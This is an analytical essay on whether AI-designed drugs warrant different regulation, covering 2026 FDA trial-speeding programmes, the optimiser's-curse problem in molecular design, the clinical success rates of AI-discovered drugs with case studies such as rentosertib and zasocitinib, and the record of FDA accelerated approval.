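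Copying the Australian rule alone might save less time than its supporters expect. HHS describes the FDA's 30-day review before a first human trial as comparable to the time in Australia and China. Removing the review would save a month at most, and would take away one check when researchers know least about the drug's effects on people. Larger time savings would have to come from what companies do before they apply and after they get permission.

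### What the US government did in 2026

HHS tried to measure those periods. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its application to begin human trials, and the range is almost 700 days. After the FDA's 30-day review, ethics review and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. Cooley quotes Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, as saying the first stage takes about 220 days in China.

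Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched on 22 June 2026, aims to shorten both periods. HHS says the FDA is partly to blame for the length of the first, because it has not told companies clearly what they must submit. Companies respond by submitting more than they need to. Some provide over six months of shelf-life data for a trial that will end sooner, or describe a commercial manufacturing process before anyone knows whether the drug works. HHS thinks clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. The FDA is also willing in certain cases to accept toxicity tests in one animal species instead of two, or methods that don't use animals, depending on how familiar the drug is and who will take it.

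To shorten the second period, the FDA is considering a rule that would have a single review board approve a trial at all its sites. In trials without federal funding, dozens of boards may currently review the same document separately. Ending this duplication would remove no safeguard as long as the remaining board reviewed the trial properly. HHS also wants companies to write better trial plans from the start, since an earlier study for the department found that 45% of changes to plans were at least partly avoidable. The programme also includes draft guidance that would let many drugs be approved on the basis of one pivotal trial. That would reduce the evidence required for approval, so it needs a different defence.

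The most ambitious measure is a pilot for faster Investigational New Drug applications (INDs). Companies will work with "qualified research institutions", such as university hospitals and contract research firms, which will advise on the animal data, the manufacturing and the trial plan. FDA staff will comment on each part of the application as it is ready. Under FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the agency alone decides whether a trial may begin.

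The FDA's expedited IND pilot will keep the 30-day review (Wicks, 2026, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). The agency hopes to save time by spotting problems earlier and by having ethics review and contracts nearly finished when it gives permission. It took applications from 15 September to 30 October, and *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (BioCentury, 2026) reported that the first INDs under the pilot should arrive in 2027.

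The National Center for Health Research, in *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), opposed the version of the pilot that the FDA proposed in June, although it thought collaboration could improve applications. The MRCT Center, in *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026), supported the goal but warned of extra complexity, cost and conflicts of interest. The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, because the FDA expects companies to pay the institutions directly once the pilot ends, and an adviser who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to tell it that a drug is not ready to be tested in people. This risk is tolerable while the FDA checks everything, but it would matter more if the agency began to rely on the advice.

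In April, two months before TrialBlazer, the FDA announced its first real-time trials. In these, FDA scientists see safety signals and endpoints while the trial is under way, using criteria they agreed with the company beforehand. In an ordinary trial, hospitals send data to the company, which analyses it and later submits it to the agency. AstraZeneca is running a real-time Phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen chose a Phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. When it announced the trials, the FDA had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's.

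The FDA's eventual aim is a "continuous" trial, with little or no pause between phases. Makary said 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time", according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, and the agency's chief AI officer thought trials could become as much as 20 to 40% shorter. Those estimates look optimistic. In Sertkaya and Berger's averages, Phase 2 begins about 11 months before Phase 1 ends, so the gap between those phases is already gone at many companies. Real-time monitoring also cannot shorten the wait for a slow disease to progress.

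The FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), published on 29 April under docket FDA-2026-N-4390, describes a proposed pilot. Companies would use AI to recruit patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. The FDA asked how to measure success and suggested the time between phases, how quickly researchers detect harms, and whether fewer drugs fail late. It also asked what to compare the AI-assisted trials with. The comparison is essential because companies that volunteer may be faster than average anyway.

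Cooley reports that the request drew nearly 200 comments. Companies and academics wanted the FDA to clarify its objectives and set specific metrics, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. The FDA had planned to choose participants in August.

Most of these measures speed up learning trials, as Teslo recommends, and leave Phase 3 about as long as before. Saving 6 to 12 months would shorten the average route from laboratory to approval by 5 to 10%. Faster early trials could also worsen the overload that Amodei predicts, because more candidates would reach the large trials sooner and compete for the same patients. Fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% are willing to take part. Under its plan, HHS may help with recruitment by requiring certified electronic health records to let doctors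 search for suitable trials during ordinary care. If AI greatly increases the number of candidates, finding patients for trials could matter more than the months saved before Phase 1.

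## The case for extra limits on AI-designed treatments

If AI produces more drug candidates and early trials become quicker to start, more people will take molecules that nobody knows much about. For this reason, some researchers want extra checks on AI-designed treatments, though hardly anyone wants to hold back everything AI designs.

### Who wants extra limits

Fan, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Exploring the ethical issues posed by AI and big data technologies*, come closest to proposing a blanket rule. They fear that if companies cut development from ten years to two, they will stop watching for harms that appear slowly, including harms to the next generation. They would require animal experiments for every AI-designed compound, even if a computer model had already predicted the results. Trials of high-risk treatments, such as heart and psychiatric drugs, would also have to follow participants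 for at least a year.

Many of these limits would change little. Companies already test nearly all new drugs in animals, so a rule requiring animal tests would matter mainly where the FDA accepts other evidence instead. There, it would deny AI-designed drugs an option that other drugs have. Researchers observe patients for only part of a drug's ten years of development, and if AI shortens only the design work, they will observe patients for as long as before.

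Other critics ask for less. In *AI And Drug Development Decisions*, the bioethicist Hayes-Mota wants a named person to sign off on each important AI-assisted decision, with records of the data behind each model. Hayes-Mota says the goal is not to slow AI down. In *From Prompt to Drug*, developers of the lung drug rentosertib discuss future systems that would run the whole discovery process themselves. They expect to have to prove that each step works before such a system's products reach patients, and for now they want people to be able to pause or veto its decisions.

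European regulators worry less about the design stage. The trade body EFPIA quotes a draft EMA paper as saying that AI in drug discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance "only affects the developer". Pink Sheet explains that a bad model usually produces a molecule that never reaches trials, or no useful molecule at all. This reasoning covers most design errors, so the case for extra limits rests on errors that laboratory tests would miss, or that nobody would test for because a model had predicted no problem.

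### Designs far from the training data

A model that predicts toxicity has learned from molecules whose effects researchers already know. In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) describe the dilemma this creates for protein design. To find a protein with new properties, an algorithm has to search away from the known examples, where its predictions are least trustworthy. They treat novelty as a matter of degree. Current methods may already reliably design proteins that are barely new, such as one that melts at a temperature one degree higher, but a protein that drives a reaction no known protein can drive is much harder to predict.

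Chemists call the range of molecules for which a model is reliable its applicability domain. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) compared searches restricted to this range with unrestricted ones in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. Their generative model designed molecules to block EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. Three other models predicted how strongly each molecule would block EGFR, how well it would resist breakdown in the body and how easily it would cross cell membranes.

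Without a limit on novelty, the team's molecules got better predicted scores but ended up far from the training data and from any known EGFR drug. The team then gave a score of zero to any molecule that was not similar enough to at least one training example for each of the three models. The new designs still scored well. Many had the core structure typical of EGFR drugs, and one was an already approved drug. The experiment compared predictions, so it doesn't prove that the stranger molecules would have failed.

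A limit like this keeps a search close to existing drugs, and moving beyond them is a large part of AI's appeal. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of between 10³³ and 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, while the largest virtual libraries hold about 10¹¹. It also says that most models for predicting a molecule's properties are not accurate enough for unexplored kinds of molecules.

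Regulators would do better to require more testing when a molecule is unfamiliar. Singh and colleagues point out that this already happens with some older toxicity models. Companies must state the model's applicability domain and typically have to back up any prediction outside it with further biological studies. The same rule could apply to any new molecule.

### One fault in many products

Suppose 20 new drugs each have a 5% chance of causing hidden harm. If the risks are independent, one drug will be harmful on average, and the chance that five or more are harmful is about 0.3%. Now suppose that one AI model designed all 20, and that the harm comes from a gap in its training data. There could then be a 5% chance that all 20 are harmful, even though the average is still one.

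An experiment by Renz and colleagues shows how models can share errors. They took data on which molecules act on a given protein and split it in half. They trained one model on the first half and used it to guide a generator toward molecules that the model would score highly. They used two other models only to check the results. One was trained on the same half from a different random starting point, and the other was trained on the second half. As the search went on, the first model's scores rose and the other two models' scores lagged behind.

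Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and then tested the models on molecules that none of them had seen. For EGFR, the guide gave its highest-scoring molecules between 0.5 and 0.6 out of 1, but the model trained on the second half gave them less than 0.2. The gap between these two models' scores widened as the guide's score rose. It did not widen in this way between the guide and the model trained on the same data. A check by a second model with the same training data may therefore repeat the first model's mistake. These datasets were small, one with only 40 active molecules, so the scores of models with better data would probably differ less.

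One precaution is to use models that work in different ways. Singh and colleagues cite an international guideline on impurities that can damage DNA. The guideline requires two complementary models, typically one statistical and one based on experts' rules.

Regulators would also need to know which products have a common origin. The developers of rentosertib recommend a machine-readable record for each design, covering the software version, the input data and the reasoning steps. If one drug turned out to be harmful, regulators could look up which others came from the same model or data and check those first. They already do something similar for drugs that work in the same way. For example, ibuprofen and related painkillers all carry a warning about heart attacks. Being able to trace related drugs is the best argument for paying attention to a drug's origin. Reviewers would not have to judge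 the records before approving a drug, so keeping them would delay no one's treatment. If every company had to record the main software and data behind its designs, nobody would need to define "AI-designed".

### How choosing the best score selects for errors

Suppose a company ranks 1,000 candidates by predicted quality. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Assume that the two are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about

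3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high score. The winner's expected true quality is only 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error. The gap grows with the size of the search:

| Candidates | Average top score | Winner's average true quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

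A larger search is still worthwhile because it finds better candidates, but the top candidate's score tends to be too high. If the score measures predicted safety, the top-scoring drug will tend to be one whose dangers the model underestimated.

The problem becomes much worse if the model makes larger errors on unfamiliar molecules. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are familiar, with errors half as variable as quality, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with errors three times as variable as quality. The best-scoring familiar candidate will score about 3.6 and have a true quality of 2.9. The best-scoring unfamiliar one will score about 7.9 but have a true quality of only 0.8. A company that trusted the scores would almost always choose the unfamiliar candidate and usually get a worse drug.

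AI generators can produce designs that score well but would make poor drugs. Docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, tends to give good scores to fatty molecules. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a test that deliberately had a generator optimise only the docking score. The highest-scoring designs were fatty molecules of a kind that dissolves poorly and sticks to many proteins, and the paper concludes that they were not meaningful.

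*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) gives an example from materials science. Researchers rewarded a generator for designing stable crystals, and it drifted to a narrow family of lithium and oxygen compounds. These looked extremely stable only because the model that scored them was flawed and there were few known compounds to compare them with. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward where comparisons were scarce, and they checked the results with a physics calculation they had not used in any reward.

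Human chemists also choose compounds using flawed predictions. Langevin's team found evidence that the generator may not have caused the failure Renz and colleagues saw. The predictive models already disagreed about ordinary molecules, so picking the highest scorers could explain the failure. When Langevin's team set tasks on which the models agreed from the start, the failure did not appear.

AI does make the problem larger. In the table, the average error for the best of a million designs is about three times that for the best of ten, a modest difference for a search 100,000 times as large. A generator's ability to change its designs in response to the score matters more. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, a flawed score does fairly limited damage when researchers use it only to rank finished designs, and more when a generator optimises for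 it. The generator can then move toward the molecules the score is most wrong about. A chemist would reject many of these on sight, which is one reason van den Broek and colleagues want experienced chemists to stay involved.

Laboratory tests can remove much of the error in software predictions. For the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, researchers measured how tightly the chosen compound bound its target, so they didn't have to rely on the predicted value.

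The risk to patients comes from using predictions in place of tests. The FDA's draft guidance asks companies to check a model on independent data, but a model can do well on ordinary molecules and still be wrong about the one a company chose for its high score. If a model helped select a drug, regulators should give its safety predictions for that drug little weight. They should ask for a measurement, or at least a prediction from a model that had no part in the search and learned from different data.

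### New candidates before old results

Some harms appear long after treatment. Suppose all the products of one AI model cause a harm that takes three years to appear. If 200 people a year join trials of these products, about 600 will have received one before the first cases emerge, compared with about 6,000 if 2,000 people a year join.

The calculation assumes that the products share a fault. If their faults are unrelated, running ten times as many trials exposes ten times as many people but doesn't change each person's risk. One drug's results would also reveal little about the next. The argument from speed therefore supports limits on groups of related products, such as gene therapies that use the same AI-designed virus shell to carry genes into cells. A regulator could cap the total number of people in trials across the group until the first participants had passed the period in which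 harm seemed likely.

Speed could also weaken the evidence for each drug. In their Petrie-Flom Center essay, Epstein and Niazi expect companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional efficacy trial at all. If regulators agreed, they would learn less about each drug just as the number of drugs was rising.

### Limits that depend on the treatment

None of the four arguments justifies a rule for everything AI designs. Together they support a narrower policy, in which certain properties of a treatment trigger a limit and evidence later lifts it:

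| Trigger | Possible limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the structure or target is unlike anything tested in people | Extra toxicity tests and a slower start to the first-in-human trial | Good results in people with this treatment or a close relative |
| Opacity: the safety case relies on a model nobody can explain | The company must still run the test that the model would replace | A record of correct predictions for similar products |
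| Irreversibility: patients cannot stop the effects | Smaller groups and longer waits between them | Follow-up that outlasts the likely latency of harm |
| Scale: many people would soon take it, or related products are also in trials | A cap on exposure, across all related products | Results from the first group |

Zasocitinib would trigger only the last of these, because psoriasis is common. Rentosertib would trigger the first, at least in its early trials, because its target is unproven. A blanket rule would apply the same limits to both pills.

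Of the possible reasons for extra limits, a model's opacity should trigger them in the fewest cases. According to GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle*, the EMA may accept uninterpretable models for some low-risk uses if interpretable ones perform worse. Using an opaque model only to suggest a molecule is low-risk in this sense, provided that the company then runs the usual tests.

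An opaque system might also hide a fault on purpose, but this is conjecture, and none of the critics above argues for it. The developers of rentosertib come closest because they want human vetoes, but their concern is that AI systems make mistakes, not that the systems might have aims of their own.

Irreversibility matters most for treatments that alter genes or can copy themselves. Researchers have already used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that "we should be very cautious" about extending this work to viruses that infect more complex life. That limit would depend on what the virus can infect, and would make just as much sense for human-designed viruses.

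Whatever triggers it, a limit delays good treatments along with bad ones. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents 2,000 deaths a year, a six-month wait would lead to about 1,000 more deaths. A regulator should therefore be able to name the harm it is waiting to rule out and say how long that harm would take to appear.

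## Whether AI-designed drugs fail less often

Amodei expects AI-designed drugs to be safer than today's drugs and to work more often. If he is right, fewer drugs will fail in testing, and regulators will have a better reason to shorten the tests. So far, AI-designed drugs seem to pass Phase 1 more often than other drugs. Nobody has shown that they pass Phase 2 more often, and very few have reached Phase 3.

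### The counts so far

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) reported the most quoted figure, that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, but few had results yet. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a later review, reports that 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2.

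These rates cover only the compounds with results, and many of those results came from the companies themselves. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that this biases the rates, since companies choose what to disclose.

"Success" is also ambiguous, because a drug can do well in a phase and still go no further. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that entered trials in 2020, is often credited as the first AI-designed drug tested in people. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts that it looked safe in Phase 1 but its makers dropped it anyway. The drug succeeded if success means that people tolerated it, but failed by the measure Sertkaya and Berger use for drugs in general, which is whether a drug moves on to the next phase.

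The health-data company IQVIA made a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled programmes at small companies and other programmes at companies of the same size (Roland 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. IQVIA checked that each company had really used AI, which made the data more reliable but left a fairly small group. Across the industry, success rates did not change from the year before.

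In a newer count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, prepared for a 2026 cancer conference, Haque and Sai-Palm found 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 60 of these had completed Phase 1 but only eight had completed Phase 2, so there is little Phase 2 evidence. Two years earlier, Jayatunga and colleagues had Phase 2 results for ten drugs from a smaller sample, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

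### What ten results can show

Four successes in ten is a rate of 40%, but ten drugs can easily do better or worse than that by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well:

| Result | Observed rate | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2: 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| If Phase 2 results were 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

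Luck is a poor explanation for the Phase 1 result. If the true success rate were 60%, Sertkaya and Berger's average for all drugs, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. The Phase 2 result, however, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to about 72%, a range that includes the 36% average for all drugs.

The comparison also depends on which industry average is used. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment-data firm PitchBook compared the same 40% with an average of 29% and saw an improvement. But PitchBook noted that only ten trials had been completed, and ten drugs with a true success rate of 29% would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

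If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate to 88% and changed nothing later, the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that win approval would still rise from Sertkaya and Berger's 12.5% to about 18%. Santoro (2026) cites an estimate from Boston Consulting Group, whose researchers led the 2024 study, that the chance of approval roughly doubles, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Both calculations assume that AI-designed drugs will do as well in Phase 3 as other drugs. Neither result is very reliable, because the first ranges from 6% to 37% across the Phase 2 interval.

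### Other reasons for passing Phase 1

AI companies may simply have chosen easier targets. Andreas Bender, a professor of machine learning in medicine, told Chemistry World that many of the targets are not very new, so companies already know something about the safety of acting on them. The chemist Derek Lowe looked at each of the 24 candidates and found that researchers had already linked nearly every target to the disease. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier paper by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that enzymes, a familiar class of drug target, made up more than 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed.

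Jayatunga and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, but reply that at least three molecules in their sample had new targets, and that all three passed Phase 1. Three drugs are too few to tell. If each had an ordinary 60% chance of passing, all three would pass about 22% of the time.

Familiar targets should also help in Phase 2, at least when earlier drugs have shown that acting on the target helps patients. If AI companies have chosen easier targets than their competitors and still do no better in Phase 2, that is a little disappointing. But Lowe's description covers both targets with a drug that works and proteins that have only been linked to a disease, and such a link is much weaker evidence.

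Another problem is that the label covers drugs AI did not design. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, as well as existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. A drug that people have already taken is more likely to pass a safety trial, whatever AI contributed. In most of the programmes in IQVIA's group, AI had designed a molecule for a known target, but in some it had only chosen the disease or the type of patient.

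Success rates also depend on which drugs companies choose to test and when they stop. A small company with one promising drug may keep testing after results that would make a large company stop. IQVIA reduced this problem by comparing companies of similar size, though companies that use AI might still differ in funding or in the diseases they work on. The choice of diseases could make AI look worse than it is, because about half of the trials in the 2024 study were for cancer, and cancer drugs have less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

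AI probably helps chemists make molecules that people can tolerate, since tolerability depends on chemistry that models have plenty of data on. But nobody yet knows how much of the Phase 1 advantage comes from better molecules and how much from easier targets.

### Rentosertib: a new target and a small trial

Rentosertib is a better test of AI than most candidates because its target was new. Insilico's software picked TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, and generated a molecule to block it. The company took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In Phase 1, Insilico tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

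The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). For 12 weeks, 17 took a placebo and 54 took rentosertib, divided equally between 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The main purpose was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives these results for the placebo and the highest single dose:

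| | Placebo | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20.3 ml | +98.4 ml |
| 95% confidence interval | −116.1 to 75.6 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 7 |

An improvement is encouraging because approved drugs only slow the disease. But the drug's effect is the difference between the groups, about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts that difference between about −10 and +250 ml, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that rentosertib had no effect on lung capacity. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing.

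The liver results are a bigger worry. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the approved drugs, which can itself affect the liver (Novara, Chirulli and colleagues, 2026, *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). Nintedanib cannot explain the other three cases. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the 60 mg daily dose finished the course, compared with 88% of those on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse than the rest, the average improvement in lung capacity could be too high.

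The researchers said that serious events caused by the treatment were uncommon and about as frequent in every group. The difference between seven serious events and three could be luck or a real harm, and the trial had too few patients to show which.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose of the Phase 3 trial on 9 September. The trial compares rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验* (2026), a Chinese news report. The main endpoint is how fast patients lose lung capacity, and the trial will also measure the time until their disease first gets worse. It will include about nine times as many patients as the two groups in the table combined. If half of them take the placebo, and individual results vary as much as before, the uncertainty from chance should shrink to about a third of its earlier size. Other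 treatments that looked promising for IPF have failed in patients, so the outcome is very uncertain.

### Zasocitinib: a known target and a large trial

Zasocitinib has far stronger results. In its two large pivotal trials, skin cleared or almost cleared in about 70% of patients on the drug and 12% on placebo. Roughly one in two patients who take it gets a result that a placebo would not have given.

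The placebo comparison gives little evidence of what AI contributed, because trials of deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 clears psoriasis. Takeda's trial comparing zasocitinib with deucravacitinib is more informative. About 23 more patients in every 100 had completely clear skin on zasocitinib. Since both pills block the same enzyme, much of the difference probably comes from the molecule and its dose. This is good evidence that a wide computer-assisted search can improve on an existing drug, even if human chemists did much of the work.

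This success is not evidence that AI can choose targets well, which was the risky part of developing rentosertib. A single drug also cannot establish a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

### REC-994: a signal that faded

Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to analyse experiments on cells, tested REC-994 against cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. REC-994 is AI-designed only in a loose sense, because software helped match an old laboratory compound, tempol, to the disease.

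In the Phase 2 trial, the abnormal areas shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, IntuitionLabs reports. With groups of about 20 people, a useless drug would do that well by luck roughly one time in ten. This risk grows when researchers test more than one dose or look at several outcomes, since any of them could produce a lucky result.

Recursion ended the programme in May 2025. Santoro writes that the drug's apparent benefit did not last, and Copo also cites limited efficacy. Chemistry World reported that Recursion dropped the programme and two others for commercial reasons. Both explanations may be true, because a company has little commercial reason to continue with a drug whose benefit has faded. But the choice between them affects the calculated success rate. If four of ten drugs succeed, leaving out one failure as a business decision raises the rate from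 40% to 44%.

If Recursion had been able to sell REC-994 based on the first results, patients might have ended up taking it for years without benefit. Longer follow-up in a small number of people prevented that.

### SGR-2921: two deaths in Phase 1

Schrödinger, the software company whose tools helped design zasocitinib, also developed its own drugs. One was SGR-2921, a pill for acute myeloid leukaemia that blocked CDC7, an enzyme cells use to copy their DNA. In Phase 1, doctors gave it to patients in increasing doses. Schrödinger stopped developing it in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

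Patients in such trials are often very ill and have few other options, so doctors accept greater risks than they would with a psoriasis pill. Even so, the deaths show why a company should not rely on a good average when deciding how to test its next drug. Tools from the same company helped produce both zasocitinib and SGR-2921, but zasocitinib's success did not protect the patients taking SGR-2921. The harm was limited because few people had taken SGR-2921 when the danger became clear.

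### Why Phase 2 is still needed

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the success rates that AI has become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, which Phase 1 tests. It also concludes that AI has not yet reduced the risk that acting on the target won't help patients, which Phase 2 tests. The Phase 2 numbers are too small to prove that AI hasn't reduced this risk, but they give no reason to assume it has.

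The AI company BenevolentAI tested its skin treatment BEN-2293 in a 28-day Phase 2a trial of 91 adults with eczema. The drug met its safety goal but missed its goals for reducing itch and inflammation, a failure that even a good safety record could not have predicted.

When more drugs pass Phase 1, more ineffective ones have to be screened out in Phase 2. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, and 40% of those that pass also succeed in Phase 2. At the ordinary Phase 1 pass rate, 60 drugs reach Phase 2 and 36 fail there. At the rate in the 2024 study, 88 reach it and 53 fail. If companies skipped Phase 2, those 53 drugs would go straight into Phase 3. At average trial sizes, about 33,000 people would then test them, instead of 12,000 in Phase 2, and nearly all would be testing something that doesn't work.

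Without Phase 2, companies would also lose the chance to compare doses in patients. Insilico tested rentosertib in healthy people first, but it could learn how the drug behaved alongside nintedanib only by testing it in patients. If the company had skipped Phase 2, it would have had to choose a dose for 320 people before learning about the liver problems.

In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says its faster discovery work does not matter unless its drugs prove safe and effective in Phase 1 to 3 trials, and it does not ask for an exemption from them.

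A stronger record could justify a shorter Phase 2, or one that merges with Phase 3. Researchers would have to decide in advance which drugs count as AI-designed and what counts as success, then follow every drug from the first person dosed, including those that companies drop for business reasons. They would also need to compare these drugs with others whose targets are equally familiar. The results would apply only to similar drugs, so many successes with drugs like zasocitinib would be weak evidence about a drug with a new target, like rentosertib. Phase 3 trials would also have to confirm most of the Phase 2 successes, which might otherwise be signals that don't hold up, like the one for REC-994.

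If 90 of 100 such drugs passed Phase 2, the true rate would probably lie between 82% and 95%, and a regulator could seriously consider asking for less. A smaller improvement would be harder to establish. Researchers would need results from about 130 drugs to have a 90% chance of showing that AI had raised the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 50%, and more if many of the drugs came from the same AI model and shared its faults. Haque and Sai-Palm found that 60 drugs had completed Phase 1. Even if all of them finished Phase 2, they would provide fewer than half the results needed.

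## Whether early markers can replace patient outcomes

Drug trials would finish much sooner if researchers could measure an early marker instead of waiting to see how patients fare. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what would make them accept new markers and simulated control groups. The FDA has approved drugs based on early markers since 1992, which provides a long record of how often they correctly predicted patient outcomes.

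### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS crisis, when people were dying before trials of new drugs could finish. It covers drugs for serious diseases that offer something existing treatments don't. The procedure, set out in FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), draft guidance for companies, runs roughly as follows:

1. The company and the FDA discuss which marker to use and how to design the confirmatory trial, the later trial that must show whether patients benefit.
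2. The company shows in a trial that its drug changes the marker. This evidence has to meet the same legal standard as the evidence for an ordinary approval.
3. The FDA decides whether the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.
4. If it is, the drug goes on sale with a label that states the uncertainty.
5. The company reports on the confirmatory trial about every six months.
6. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. If not, the FDA can withdraw it.

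The third step is a matter of judgement, with no numerical threshold. The FDA considers how well scientists understand the disease, whether the marker tracks the outcome, and whether other drugs that changed the marker also helped patients. Lower blood pressure is good enough evidence for an ordinary approval, because many different drugs that reduce it also prevent strokes. A lower temperature in someone with an infection isn't good enough even for accelerated approval, because a drug can bring down a fever without affecting the infection.

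For 30 years, companies could start the confirmatory trial after approval. By then patients could get the drug from their doctors, and few wanted to risk getting a placebo. Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the FDA can now refuse approval until the trial is under way. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes that a trial should count as under way if it has begun enrolling, has a reasonable completion date, and is making progress that suggests it will finish on time. The agency may insist on full enrolment if recruiting would be especially hard after approval, and may make exceptions for very rare diseases. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

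The 2022 law also sped up withdrawals. The FDA can use the faster procedure if a company neglects its trial, the trial fails, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company advertises it misleadingly. The company can still appeal in writing and meet the commissioner. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a review for an institute that assesses the value of drugs, reports that only three companies have ever contested a withdrawal (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). Under the old rules, withdrawal took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Under the new rules, it took seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug.

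### The record since 1992

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by mid-2025, according to *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (FDA, 2025). A drug is counted once for each disease it treats. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* followed the approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies.

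In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined whether cancer drugs helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. They looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up.

| | All drugs, 1992–2025 (Ronnebaum) | Cancer drugs, 2013–2017 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
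| Converted to full approval | 60% | 63% |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 26% | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 14% | 22% |
| Shown to improve survival or quality of life | not measured | 43% |

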